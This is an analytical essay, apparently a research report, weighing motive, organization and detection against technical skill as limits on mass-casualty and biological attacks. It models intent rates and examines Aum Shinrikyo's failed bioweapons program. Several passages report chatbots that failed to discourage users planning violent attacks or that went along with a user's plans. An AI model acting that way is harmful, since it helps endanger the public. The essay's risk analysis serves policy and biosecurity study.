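# Do motive, organization and the risk of being caught limit mass-casualty attacks more than technical skill does?

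## What does it mean to call motive, organization or detection the bottleneck?

A mass-casualty attack is a deliberate attack meant to kill large numbers of people. Such attacks are rare, and those using biological weapons are rarer still. Abi Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States. There is no agreed death toll that defines "large". Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use two US state laws on AI as a benchmark. Those laws set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, while some AI companies' safety policies refer to damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

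AI has made it more important to know why mass-casualty attacks are so rare. If people who want to kill on this scale fail mostly because they lack scientific skill, a chatbot that teaches the skill removes the main protection against them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned of roughly this: a powerful AI for rent would give intelligence to people who are malicious but otherwise average. A rival explanation is that few people want to carry out such an attack, the groups that try are badly run, and the police stop many plots. If so, an AI tutor may add less danger than Amodei fears, because hardly anyone would use it to plan an attack.

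### Who holds the view

David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that the first thing to ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it". Manheim's answer is that most people do not want to do it: "They're busy." The security writer Bruce Schneier made a fuller case in *Where Are All the Terrorist Attacks?*, written after the failed Times Square car bombing of 2010. Schneier pointed out that guns, bombs and crowds are all easy to find, so a lack of means cannot explain why attacks are rare. Schneier's explanation was that there are few terrorists, conspiracies are hard to hold together, and plotters make mistakes and get caught.

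The biosecurity practitioners whom Olvera interviewed add that biological weapons are bad weapons, because an attacker cannot aim or time a virus and cannot easily protect friends from it. People who want to cause harm still weigh drawbacks against benefits, and for almost any goal a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is the better choice. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, likewise asks why an angry loner with a high school degree would not buy a rifle instead, and whether someone like that would really work alone for the whole project and tell nobody.

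Together, these remarks form a serious argument that most would-be attackers drop out before laboratory skill matters. Anyone set on killing already has simple methods available. Someone who chooses a difficult weapon instead must want something the simple methods can't provide, complete a long project, and keep it secret throughout.

Few of the people usually cited for this view hold it without qualification, though. Olvera's practitioners also think biological weapons are hard to make. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whom Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* introduces as a key voice on the subject, stresses both organizational trouble and missing laboratory know-how. Some writers who doubt that AI will transform terrorism point to technical difficulty instead. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally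 Change Terrorist Threats*, hold that the difficulty of making and deploying chemical, biological and radiological weapons largely explains their rare use. Peter Bergen, in CTC Sentinel (2026), also blames high barriers to entry for terrorists' past failures with such weapons, and worries about what happens when AI lowers those barriers. The essay *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* goes furthest, saying that large numbers of people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available.

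### The four factors

The dispute concerns four things that an attack needs.

Motive here means the intent rate, the share of a population that would seriously try such an attack in a given year. Group competence is a group's ability to recruit, plan, coordinate, learn from failure and finish a project. A lone actor (an individual or very small group that no organization or state directs) has nobody to manage but still has to plan and finish the project. Detection risk is the chance that someone discovers the plot and stops it in time. The technical steps are the scientific and engineering work of making the weapon.

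Analysts do not always separate these factors. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes six attributes for describing a threat actor (a person or group that might carry out an attack) before a developer releases a model. It lists organizational capacity separately from technical sophistication and prior domain knowledge, and has no attribute for motive. That is reasonable for a scheme about capacities, but a test built on it starts with someone who has already decided to attack.

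Organization and technical skill are also hard to separate when the skill depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* describes how biologists learn it like apprentices, by failing repeatedly beside someone who has done the work for years. If a group's scientists cannot do an experiment, one historian could therefore attribute the failure to a lack of technical skill, and another to poor management, such as hiring the wrong people or giving them no time to practice.

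AI companies focus mostly on the technical steps. They measure uplift, the increase in someone's chance of success from using AI instead of the tools they had before. They worry especially about novices, people without specialist training in the relevant science. OpenAI's "High" threshold, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, covers a model that gives novices meaningfully more help toward creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021.

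### A toy example

Because an attack needs all four factors to go the attacker's way, its expected frequency is roughly a product. Anterola and colleagues write expected harm as the number of attempts a year, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from a success. They then split the probability of success into stages, and count each stage's probability only among attackers who got through the stages before it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a similar breakdown and sets a baseline of little or no AI use, against which analysts can estimate uplift. Leaving harm aside, the sum looks like this:

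expected attacks = would-be attackers × share well enough organized × share technically successful × share undetected

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 10 would-be attackers a decade. One in ten is organized well enough to mount a real attempt, which leaves 1. One in ten of those succeeds technically, which leaves 0.1. Half of those escape detection, which gives 0.05 attacks a decade, or one every 200 years.

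Doubling any one of the four numbers doubles the result, to one attack a century, whether that number was large or small to begin with. Raising the undetected share from 50% to 100% has the same effect as raising technical success from 10% to 20%.

### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

Strictly speaking, the bottleneck is the factor that, if eased, would most increase the number of successful attacks. The toy example shows why people who use the word can misunderstand each other. They may mean the smallest factor, the factor with the most room to rise, or the factor that AI can change.

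Taking the bottleneck to be the smallest factor is the most natural reading but the least reliable, because which factor is smallest depends on how the numbers are written. In the example, organization and technical success tie at 10%. But suppose the country has 100 million people. Ten would-be attackers a decade is one a year, which can be written as an annual intent rate of one in 100 million. Motive is then by far the smallest number, although the danger is the same.

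A step's low probability does matter in some settings. Adding ten percentage points to a 10% chance doubles it, whereas adding ten points to a 50% chance raises it by only a fifth. *Who Should We Fear More*, by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, reaches a related result by modeling actors of differing power who must pass a chain of steps. Each actor's chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve, and when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on success. The curve's shape helps explain this, because an actor with a fair chance at the hardest step will nearly always pass the easy ones, so making those even easier barely raises the overall chance of success.

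That is really a point about room to rise, which the invented numbers make concrete:

| Factor | Invented value | Ceiling | Most it could multiply the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers a decade | 10 | none short of the whole population | no practical limit in arithmetic |
| Well enough organized | 10% | 100% | 10 times |
| Technically successful | 10% | 100% | 10 times |
| Undetected | 50% | 100% | 2 times |

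If the police already miss half of all plots, even a perfect method of hiding could at most double the number of attacks. If they miss only 5%, it could multiply the number by twenty, so the effect depends heavily on the true figure. Even if hiding could only double the number of attacks, better detection could still reduce it substantially. If police stopped 90% of these plots instead of half, the number of attacks would fall to a fifth, or one in a thousand years. Detection could therefore be an excellent place to spend money even if AI is unlikely to increase attacks much by helping plotters hide.

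A factor may also be unable to rise as far in practice as the arithmetic allows. Nobody expects the intent rate to approach 100%, and a difficult weapon may fail for reasons that teaching can't fix. For AI policy, the important question is how much AI would change each factor. Suppose it triples the technical success rate, from 10% to 30%, and changes nothing else. The number of attacks also triples, from 0.05 to 0.15 a decade. If AI also doubles the share of groups that are well enough organized, the number rises to 0.3, six times the original. Olvera acknowledges that AI can help with planning and coordination as well as with the science, so the combined case deserves attention.

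A factor that AI cannot change cancels out of this comparison, however small it is. The rarity of would-be attackers therefore doesn't by itself support the common inference that technical help hardly matters. With 1 would-be attacker a decade instead of 10, tripling technical success still triples the total, from 0.005 to 0.015. The absolute danger remains reassuringly low because so few people have the motive.

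The inference does hold in some cases. Imagine a country with 1 would-be attacker a decade, a 10% chance that this person or group is well enough organized, a 50% chance of escaping detection, and no technical difficulty, so that every organized attacker who escapes detection succeeds. The total is again 0.05 attacks a decade, or one every 200 years, so an observer who only counted attacks could not tell this country from the one in the original example. But here technical help adds nothing, because no one fails for lack of skill. Defenders of the strong form of the view therefore have to show that motivated and organized people seldom fail on the technical steps, or that AI cannot help them where they do. Showing that motive is rare is not enough. The record provides little evidence to settle this. Steph Batalis of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer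 that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in history, which makes it hard to say whether knowledge is the real barrier.

The technical factor is itself a chain of stages, and the same confusion recurs within it. Anterola and colleagues argue that large gains on the stages that need information may not change the real risk much while the stages that need physical resources or hands-on skill remain very hard. If the chances of passing each stage are multiplied together, the gain still multiplies the total, but that total was tiny to begin with. They also caution that when an attacker could pass a stage by any of several routes, the chance of passing is higher than the chance on any single route. Two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance of passing, so an analyst who enters only one of them will make the barrier look stronger than it is.

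### Why the factors are not independent

The toy example gives every organized group the same 10% chance of technical success, but in reality motive and skill are not independent. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adopts the writer Holden Karnofsky's view that there is little or no overlap between the people who know how to make a biological weapon and the people who wish to use one. If that is right, technical success among would-be attackers is much less likely than the number of trained biologists would suggest, and AI could raise it for the people who have the motive but lack the skill. The rarity of motive among scientists and the rarity of scientific skill among the motivated are then the same fact, so calling either one "the" bottleneck is somewhat arbitrary.

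Motive also depends partly on technical difficulty. If attackers weigh drawbacks against benefits, as Olvera's practitioners believe, a weapon that becomes easier to make will tempt some people who would have dismissed it before. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, therefore assumes that twice the share of science graduates would try once AI help is good enough. The effect could be weaker than this suggests, because the same AI also makes bombs and cyberattacks easier, so attackers may still prefer the same weapons as before.

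Different kinds of competence tend to occur together. Anterola and colleagues note that a team able to clear one laboratory stage is more likely to clear the next, because both require the same skills. Organizational and scientific ability may be linked in a similar way. In the extreme case, if every well-organized group in the toy example is also technically able, the one organized attempt a decade always succeeds technically and goes undetected half the time. The total is then 0.5 attacks a decade instead of 0.05. Multiplying population averages as if they were independent would, in this case, understate the number of attacks tenfold.

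Other links work against the attacker. A group can make up for missing skills by recruiting, but Schneier observes that plotters are more likely to get caught if they involve many people or take a long time to plan. If bringing in specialists doubles a group's chance of technical success but halves its chance of staying hidden, the group gains nothing. A capable AI might differ from a human recruit in this respect. If it supplied the skill without adding another person who could talk, and also shortened the project, it would improve the group's chance of staying hidden as well as its chance of technical success. If technical success rose from 10% to 20% and the undetected share from 50% to 60%, the toy total would rise from 0.05 to 0.12 attacks a decade, compared with 0.10 from the technical gain alone.

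## How few people want to kill on a mass scale, and can AI change that?

The toy example used an invented figure of 10 would-be attackers a decade. Nobody knows the real number, but it must be small. The United States has 5 to 8 homicides a year per 100,000 people, and Righetti observes that people who want to kill hundreds of thousands at random are a far rarer subset. The evidence that few people have this motive comes partly from the weapons that violent people choose and partly from attempts to count those who wanted to do something worse.

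### Why attackers choose simpler weapons

In 2016 Omar Mateen shot and killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five, although the FBI's suspect was an anthrax researcher. Global Security Review's *Is Bioterrorism Really on the Horizon?* contrasts the letters with the 2016 truck attack in Nice, which killed 86 people and required little more than the ability to drive. According to Daily Kos' *Guns have become the terrorists weapon of choice*, guns accounted for 85% of terrorist killings in the United States from 2002 to 2014.

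The comparison is slightly misleading, because whoever posted the anthrax letters addressed them to journalists and members of Congress. The five deaths don't measure what someone trying to kill a crowd might have done. Still, an attacker doesn't need a laboratory to kill a hundred people or more. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) cites the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, and the ISIS attacks in Paris, which killed 130. It argues that terrorists' most likely violent use of AI is to make conventional attacks like these more effective.

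Whether a simple weapon is good enough depends on what the attacker wants. Extremists who pursue biological weapons may have any of four strategic aims: mobilization (winning attention and supporters for a cause), intimidation (frightening a population or government into giving in), attrition (inflicting losses until the enemy can no longer bear them), and annihilation (destroying the enemy outright).

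Biological weapons are poorly suited to mobilization and intimidation. They are harder to obtain and use than guns and bombs, and they are likely to turn the public against whoever uses them, which is a serious drawback for a group that needs recruits. Attrition and annihilation depend on the number of deaths, so a group with either aim has more reason to want a biological weapon, especially as the technical barriers fall.

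Most terrorists want attention or political gain, so most have little use for a contagious disease, which could also spread to people they would rather not kill. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists toward chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread from person to person, rather than something like Ebola.

The four aims do not predict weapon choice perfectly. ISIS worked on botulinum toxin in 2014 for use in Europe, probably to intimidate people there. It had limited ability to strike outside Iraq and Syria, so it concentrated on large, complex plots to make the most of a few attacks. A group with few opportunities may therefore want a spectacular weapon even if it only hopes to frighten people.

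### Do terrorists even want what they say they want?

In *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern doubts that political aims explain much terrorism. Drawing heavily on the political scientist Max Abrahms, Gwern points out that only 4% of 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006 obtained their strategic demands. Groups also change their platforms, fight rivals who have the same platform, and reject compromises that would give them much of what they ask for. They often carry on after the original grievance has gone.

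Gwern argues that people become terrorists for company and status. Recruits tend to follow friends and relatives into a group, and former Colombian insurgents who had stayed to the end listed social needs and a sense of importance among their reasons. On this theory, a typical member has little reason to spend years on a weapon that might kill everyone the group hopes to impress.

Gwern also asks why terrorists so rarely repeat the attacks that do the most damage for the least money. Al-Qaeda's magazine reported that one plot against cargo aircraft cost $4,200. Osama bin Laden boasted that the September 11 attacks cost $500,000 and did a million times as much damage. If damage were the real goal, one would expect many more attempts like these. Gwern's companion essay, *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, adds that the most common number of casualties in a terrorist attack is close to zero. This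 is consistent with Righetti's figures from the Global Terrorism Database, which show that only about a quarter of terrorist attacks in Europe, and 11% of those in the United States, kill anyone.

But incompetence would also explain many of these facts. A group that never wins its demands may still want them, and someone whose bomb kills nobody may have hoped to kill dozens. The theory also fits organized groups better than lone actors, who have no comrades to please. And even if company and status motivate nearly all terrorists, someone who sets out to kill thousands is an exception, so we can learn little about them from typical terrorists.

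### The attacker who wants a catastrophe

Abhishaike Mahajan, in *Reasons to be pessimistic (and optimistic) on the future of biosecurity*, asks why someone would use a biological weapon when a much simpler act of violence would have roughly the same result. An attacker content with dozens or hundreds of deaths usually has no good reason to. But an attacker who wants to kill tens of millions of people would need a nuclear weapon or a pandemic. Nuclear weapons are practically impossible for a private group to obtain, while pandemic viruses, though far from easy to make, are the subject of a large open scientific literature.

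This reply limits the argument from weapon choice to attacks below a certain size. It means Mateen's choice of a rifle is no evidence about people who want a catastrophe, because a rifle cannot cause one. The reply does not show how many such people there are.

Some ideologies could lead people to want to kill on a mass scale. Righetti lists doomsday cults, eco-terrorism and anti-natalism, the belief that it is wrong to bring new people into the world. Experts say that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been more accessible at the time. Lone actors may also be more willing than groups to kill indiscriminately, since they have fewer allies they would want to protect. A few attackers might choose an epidemic weapon because its novelty would make it especially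 shocking and likely to attract publicity.

People with extreme beliefs don't always choose an exotic weapon, even when they have AI to consult. Righetti notes that some people with ideologies of this kind have already experimented with AI, and cites the May 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. Federal investigators said the suspects had used an AI chat program to research explosives (Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, *Beyond Misuse*, 2026).

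### Putting a number on intent

An estimate of the intent rate depends on what counts as intent. Some people might say in a survey that a pandemic would be good. Fewer would press a button to start one, and fewer still would work to make a pathogen. Righetti counts only those who would put in at least a month of serious, sustained effort in a given year. The weapon is a virus capable of causing an epidemic, defined in the model as one that kills at least 10,000 people.

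Nobody has carried out an attack like that, so Righetti uses rates from reference classes, which are sets of past events that seem similar enough to be informative.

The most obvious evidence is past attempts to acquire biological weapons. A database of these attempts lists 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which individuals pursued biological agents other than toxins. About half of them seem to have had a degree. Righetti divides six or seven cases over 30 years by a population of about 21 million science graduates, which gives roughly 0.01 cases per million graduates a year. Some of the 13 would not have wanted an epidemic, but the database must also miss people who did, and Righetti assumes that these errors roughly cancel out.

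Rose Hadshar took a stricter approach for the same report, asking which past groups would have sought pandemic agents if synthetic biology had made that feasible. Hadshar found one strong case, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones, including al-Qaeda and ISIS. Adjusting for doubt and education gives about 2.5 cases from 1970 to 2024, or roughly 0.002 per million a year.

Righetti's other main reference class is violence such as mass shootings, serial killings, pilot suicides and plots to assassinate US presidents. Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than any of these, but suspects the records miss a large share of attempts. As a compromise, the report assumes that attempts at epidemic terrorism are about as common as publicly known assassination plots, and puts the rate at 0.1 per million.

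The two headline rates, 0.01 and 0.1, differ partly because the lower one is based on people who sought biological agents, while the higher one uses a more familiar crime as a stand-in, on the assumption that many attempts go unrecorded.

But an arithmetic error also seems to explain much of the gap. The report's main text divides 32 assassination plots by 400 million person-years (a person-year is one person living for one year), which gives 0.08 per million, or about 0.1 after rounding. The United States has had an average of about 175 million adults over the nearly 80 years since the Second World War, or about 14 billion person-years. Dividing 32 by that gives roughly one plot per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million. The report's appendix contains this lower figure. With the correction, presidential assassination plots are rarer than the biological cases.

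| Basis of the estimate in Righetti | Rate per million people a year |
|---|---|
| Recorded pursuit of biological agents, science graduates | about 0.01 |
| Past cases that might have turned to pandemic agents | about 0.002 |
| Plots against US presidents, main text | about 0.1 |
| Plots against US presidents, appendix | about 0.0025 |
| Number of people with relevant extreme beliefs, times the share who act on such beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 |
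| Survey of forecasters, on science graduates | about 0.1 |
| Survey of forecasters, on biology PhDs with laboratory training | about 10 |

The survey asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, what share of each group would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon. Righetti treats their answers as an upper bound and suspects that some of them misread the question, since two answered one in 1,000. Even the central estimate for biologists, 10 per million, is hard to believe. The model has about 150,000 biology PhDs with laboratory training, so that rate would mean that one or two of them set out to cause an epidemic every year.

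Righetti settles on 0.3 per million for these biologists, 0.03 for science graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. The rate is higher for biologists partly because they are more aware that such a weapon is possible. The plausible ranges are wide, running from 0.003 to 0.3 for science graduates.

The arithmetic slip may matter here, because 0.03 is about halfway between 0.01 and 0.1 on a multiplicative scale. If 0.0025 replaced 0.1, the halfway point would be 0.005, near the bottom of Righetti's range. With the model's 20 million science graduates, 0.03 would mean one serious would-be attacker every 20 months, and 0.005 would mean one every 10 years. Most such attackers would lack the skill to succeed. Almost all the experts Righetti interviewed thought the motive exceptionally rare, which is consistent with either figure, though several thought an attempt could plausibly happen once in a generation.

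### Why the true rate could be higher

Public records are incomplete. US police forces below the federal level have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes that they handle themselves, and they may choose not to publicize plots they stop. Would-be attackers who give up may leave no record.

Righetti uses ricin, a poison, to illustrate how large the gap might be. The United States has had about eight public ricin incidents this century, or 0.3 a year. Some experts told Righetti they felt strongly that more than 10 people a year intended to use it, which is over 30 times that rate. If records of attempts at epidemic weapons missed the same share, the rate would rise from 0.01 to 0.3 per million graduates, and the model's 20 million graduates would produce six would-be attackers a year instead of one every five years.

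That correction is probably too large. Ricin does not spread from person to person, and someone who wants to poison an enemy with it may not want to kill strangers. The two ricin attempts that Olvera lists used letters and killed no one. If there are thirty hidden poisoners for every known one, the public record is poor, but people planning epidemics may not be equally well hidden. The figure of 10 a year is an expert guess.

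oliviahelens, in *The Lucretius Problem of Biosecurity*, replies to Mahajan that past attacks are already strong evidence of motive, so that the remaining question is competence. The examples are the anthrax letters, about ten biological attacks by Aum Shinrikyo, and the Rajneeshee cult, which contaminated salad bars with Salmonella in 1984 and made 751 people ill. These cases do prove that the number of people willing to use biological weapons is above zero. Only Aum clearly wanted mass death, however. The Rajneeshees were trying to influence a local election. One clear case in about four decades is roughly what a very low intent rate would produce.

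A more serious problem is that an average over several decades may be a poor guide to the next decade, because terrorism comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and about half came from people inspired by the movement but unconnected to any group. Some studies also suggest that media coverage of suicides and public shootings leads to imitation. One well-publicized biological attack, even a failed one, could also inspire imitators.

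COVID-19 is a partial test because it showed people what a virus can do. It does not seem to have made ISIS or al-Qaeda think more about biological weapons. *Going Viral*, an analysis of the pandemic's implications for bioterrorism, concludes that the pandemic might encourage bioterrorism by apocalyptic cults and some radical environmentalists, far-right extremists and Islamists, but is more likely to discourage most other terrorist groups. This is somewhat reassuring, but a natural pandemic has no attacker for others to imitate, and lone actors may respond differently from organizations.

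### Can a chatbot create the motive?

Righetti doubles the intent rate to allow for better AI help, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million for science graduates and from 0.01 to 0.02 per million for people without such training. The extra attackers are people who try because they expect to succeed. If AI persuaded someone to want mass death, that would be a different effect.

Counterterrorism analysts who worry about persuasion by AI often cite Jaswant Singh Chail, who planned to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II and discussed the plan with an AI "girlfriend", a chatbot named Sarai. Chail was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021, and a British court later convicted him of treason.

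Chail's case shows that someone who intends to kill may confide in a chatbot. It is much weaker evidence that AI can give someone that intention, because discussing a plan with a chatbot is different from getting the idea from one. It also provides little evidence about mass-casualty attacks, since Chail wanted to kill one particular person.

A chatbot that someone confides in can still make things worse. HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* discusses whether conversations with AI reinforce a person's grievance, make violent thoughts seem normal, or help someone turn distress into a definite plan. A chatbot may also be less likely than a friend to try to talk someone out of an attack. Veilleux-Lepage cites a 2026 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that nine in ten leading chatbots failed to reliably discourage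 users who were planning violent attacks.

Some evidence also suggests that AI can write effective propaganda. Veilleux-Lepage describes an experiment with more than 8,000 participants in which AI-generated propaganda was as persuasive as the work of professional human propagandists, and more persuasive when people selected the best of it. Millar (2026) is concerned about an older form of AI, the recommendation algorithms that choose what social media users see. Millar cites a 2019 investigation in which people who began with mainstream political videos gradually received more extreme material, including content from white nationalists. The man who attacked mosques in Christchurch that year presented the attack as content for such algorithms to spread. This shows how algorithms can shape the form of an attack, but not whether they made him want to kill.

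But persuading people of a political claim in an experiment is very different from turning them into killers. Becoming a terrorist is a complicated social process that technology rarely causes on its own. Most people resist persuasion, interpret messages in the light of what they already believe, and ignore much of what they see. AI lets extremists produce more propaganda, but it also lets everyone else produce more content, including messages against extremism, and the audience has no more attention than before. Jihadist groups have an additional problem because their followers value recognized religious authorities and are unlikely to see a chatbot as one. Researchers have not yet found terrorists using AI to aim tailored propaganda at susceptible individuals, and nobody has shown how to automate radicalization from start to finish.

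Gwern's theory gives a further reason for doubt, since people who join a group for company will not get much of it from a stream of AI-generated posters. A companion chatbot, however, offers a lonely person something like a relationship. That could encourage violence if the chatbot goes along with whatever the user proposes, but it could also satisfy a need that an extremist group would otherwise have met. It is hard to guess which effect would be larger.

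These doubts concern AI's effect on large numbers of people, but the intent rate depends on very few. With Righetti's figure of 0.03 per million, one more would-be attacker every 20 months among 20 million science graduates would double the rate. A 2025 survey that Veilleux-Lepage cites found that 34% of US adults had used ChatGPT, so AI could double the number of would-be attackers while influencing almost none of its users. There is no evidence of automated radicalization on this scale, but an experiment with 8,000 people could not detect an effect on one person in 33 million, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be for a more common crime.

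### AI as a source of grievance

AI might also give a motive to people who never use it. Veilleux-Lepage, of the Royal Military College of Canada, argues that terrorism research has concentrated on how violent people use AI and has neglected how AI affects the conditions that make people violent. Veilleux-Lepage sorts the possible grievances into three domains. The first is economic and includes lost jobs, concentrated wealth and the strain data centers put on local electricity and water. The second covers the state and other institutions, which may fail to regulate AI or may use it for surveillance and killing. The third is personal and social life, where AI may weaken communities or directly harm someone.

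These domains share an "accountability gap". AI spreads a decision across so many people and systems that no one seems responsible. An automated system may replace a worker whom no executive decided to dismiss. An algorithm may deny someone benefits because of choices its designers made months earlier, without knowing anything about that person. Veilleux-Lepage expects that some people who cannot find a culprit will blame whoever or whatever visibly represents the system. AI is also spreading faster than laws, courts and retraining programs can adapt, so people may conclude that peaceful complaint is useless.

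Two incidents in April 2026 seem to fit. Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Investigators recovered writings warning that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. Four days earlier, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a data center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers".

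Hundreds of millions of people have such worries, yet fewer than a handful of alleged attackers had acted on them when Veilleux-Lepage wrote. Veilleux-Lepage answers this objection by arguing that grievance is necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient, since other processes of radicalization must then act on a small minority. That is a reasonable defense of the theory, but it makes the theory nearly useless for estimating an intent rate, because we can't infer from a grievance shared by hundreds of millions of people whether two of them will attack or two thousand.

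*Artificial Intelligence and the Structural Drivers of Political Violence* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which summarizes the argument, lists data centers, AI executives and local policymakers among the likely targets. If the security around an executive becomes too tight, attackers may turn to researchers or to the power substations that serve a company's buildings. People who choose these targets want to punish someone or stop something, and killing strangers at random would mostly harm people who share their complaint. Veilleux-Lepage describes a possible "demonstrative attacker", who wants better regulation and attacks AI infrastructure to show how poorly protected it is. A biological weapon would serve such aims badly because they are closer to intimidation and mobilization than to annihilation.

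Grievance against AI could still increase the number of people who want mass death. Olvera, who is generally skeptical about AI and bioweapons, accepts that large economic shifts could create more disgruntled people interested in such weapons. If unemployment or fear of extinction made ten times as many people desperate, and the same tiny fraction of them wanted a massacre, there would be ten times as many would-be attackers. Kaczynski's case is a reason not to dismiss this possibility, because hostility to technology drove his bombing campaign and experts think he might have pursued a virus.

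Hostility to AI may be most dangerous when combined with an ideology that already approves of killing strangers. AlterNet, summarizing a Guardian report, describes two people who attacked a mosque in San Diego, called themselves "ecofascists" and cited "AI slop" (low-quality AI-generated content) as a motivation. It is hard to know how much AI contributed in such a case, because an ecofascist's reasons for attacking a mosque do not depend on AI.

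## Why have groups with money and scientists failed?

The leaders of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to bring on the end of the world, and they had money, laboratories and trained scientists. On March 20, 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people (13 in early counts). Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, puts the number of injured at more than 5,500. Aum had also spent years trying to kill on a larger scale with biological weapons, but those attacks seem to have harmed no one.

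Both sides of the dispute cite that second failure. It may show that a badly run group wastes whatever talent it has, or that the technical steps are too hard even for groups with talent and money.

### A rich cult that expected the apocalypse

Shoko Asahara, an acupuncturist, founded Aum as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that it had about 4,000 members by 1989. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Peter Bergen writes in CTC Sentinel that followers donated hundreds of millions of dollars and that the cult recruited some of Japan's brightest young people.

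Asahara's prophecy grew more violent over time. He first said that Aum would prevent the apocalypse, then that the apocalypse was inevitable and only cult members would survive it, and finally that the cult had to hasten it. The last change seems to have followed the parliamentary elections of 1990, in which Aum spent millions of dollars and won almost no votes.

Some of the cult's weapons plans were unrealistic. Members visited an archive in Serbia to study Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines, and the cult bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium for a nuclear bomb. The chemical and biological programs were more serious. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and later did doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor.

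Most of what outsiders know about the biological program comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the team, which interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical weapons because those had killed people. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, thinks nobody had questioned the leaders in any detail about the biological program before. The interviews took place many years after the events, and prisoners may have reasons to slant their accounts, so some important points remain guesses.

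### How Asahara's circle ran the program

About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle did the most sensitive work themselves, including assassinations and the release of chemical and biological agents. Ordinary members helped staff the production facilities, probably often without knowing what they were making.

This arrangement helped hold the group together. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body secretly burned. Cult members then killed the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave, and later a lawyer for members' families, along with the lawyer's wife and one-year-old son. People who had taken part in these crimes could hardly quit or go to the police.

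Asahara's cult managed its weapons research poorly. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that leaders exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please Asahara. He also seems to have chosen projects on impulse. The work on botulinum toxin began after he asked for the name of the most potent poison and a disciple suggested botulinum. The biological program resumed in 1992 after a long break, apparently on another of his whims.

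The cult also ignored its own results. Mice given the supposed toxin showed no ill effects, and a member who fell into a tank of it nearly drowned but did not get sick. In 1990 the cult nevertheless sprayed large amounts of it near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and other targets. Three years later it mass-produced anthrax bacteria, again with no evidence that they were dangerous.

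These are failures of group competence. A well-run project would have stopped after the tests on mice, found out what was wrong and either fixed it or given up. But Aum kept returning to unconventional weapons after failures that would have discouraged most groups, and its chemical work eventually produced sarin. Danzig found this persistence striking, and it makes the cult's incompetence less reassuring, because a group that keeps trying may eventually succeed at something.

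### What fear of the police did

The Japanese police did little to hinder Aum. The study, as quoted by CNAS, describes their pursuit of the cult as "remarkably lax". In 1993 people living near one of Aum's buildings complained about a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling from the air. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later.

Yet even occasional police action set Aum back. In the fall of 1990 police arrested three of its leaders for fraud over a land purchase, not knowing that the cult was building chemical weapons facilities on the land. The leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled both their chemical and biological facilities, so in this case the risk of detection they perceived mattered more than the actual risk. The biological program did not recover until 1992.

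Fear of leaving a trail also limited where the cult would look for bacteria, which may be one reason it never obtained a dangerous strain. By March 1995 the leaders were facing a raid, and they ordered the subway attack at short notice, partly to disrupt the investigation. The rush made the weapon weaker, so police pressure probably saved many lives in Tokyo, but it may also have brought the attack forward. Police were raiding the cult's premises throughout Japan within 48 hours of the attack (Olson 1999, *Aum Shinrikyo*).

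### Sorting the failures

Nearly every mistake Aum made could go under more than one heading, so counting the mistakes under each is an unreliable way to judge which factor mattered most.

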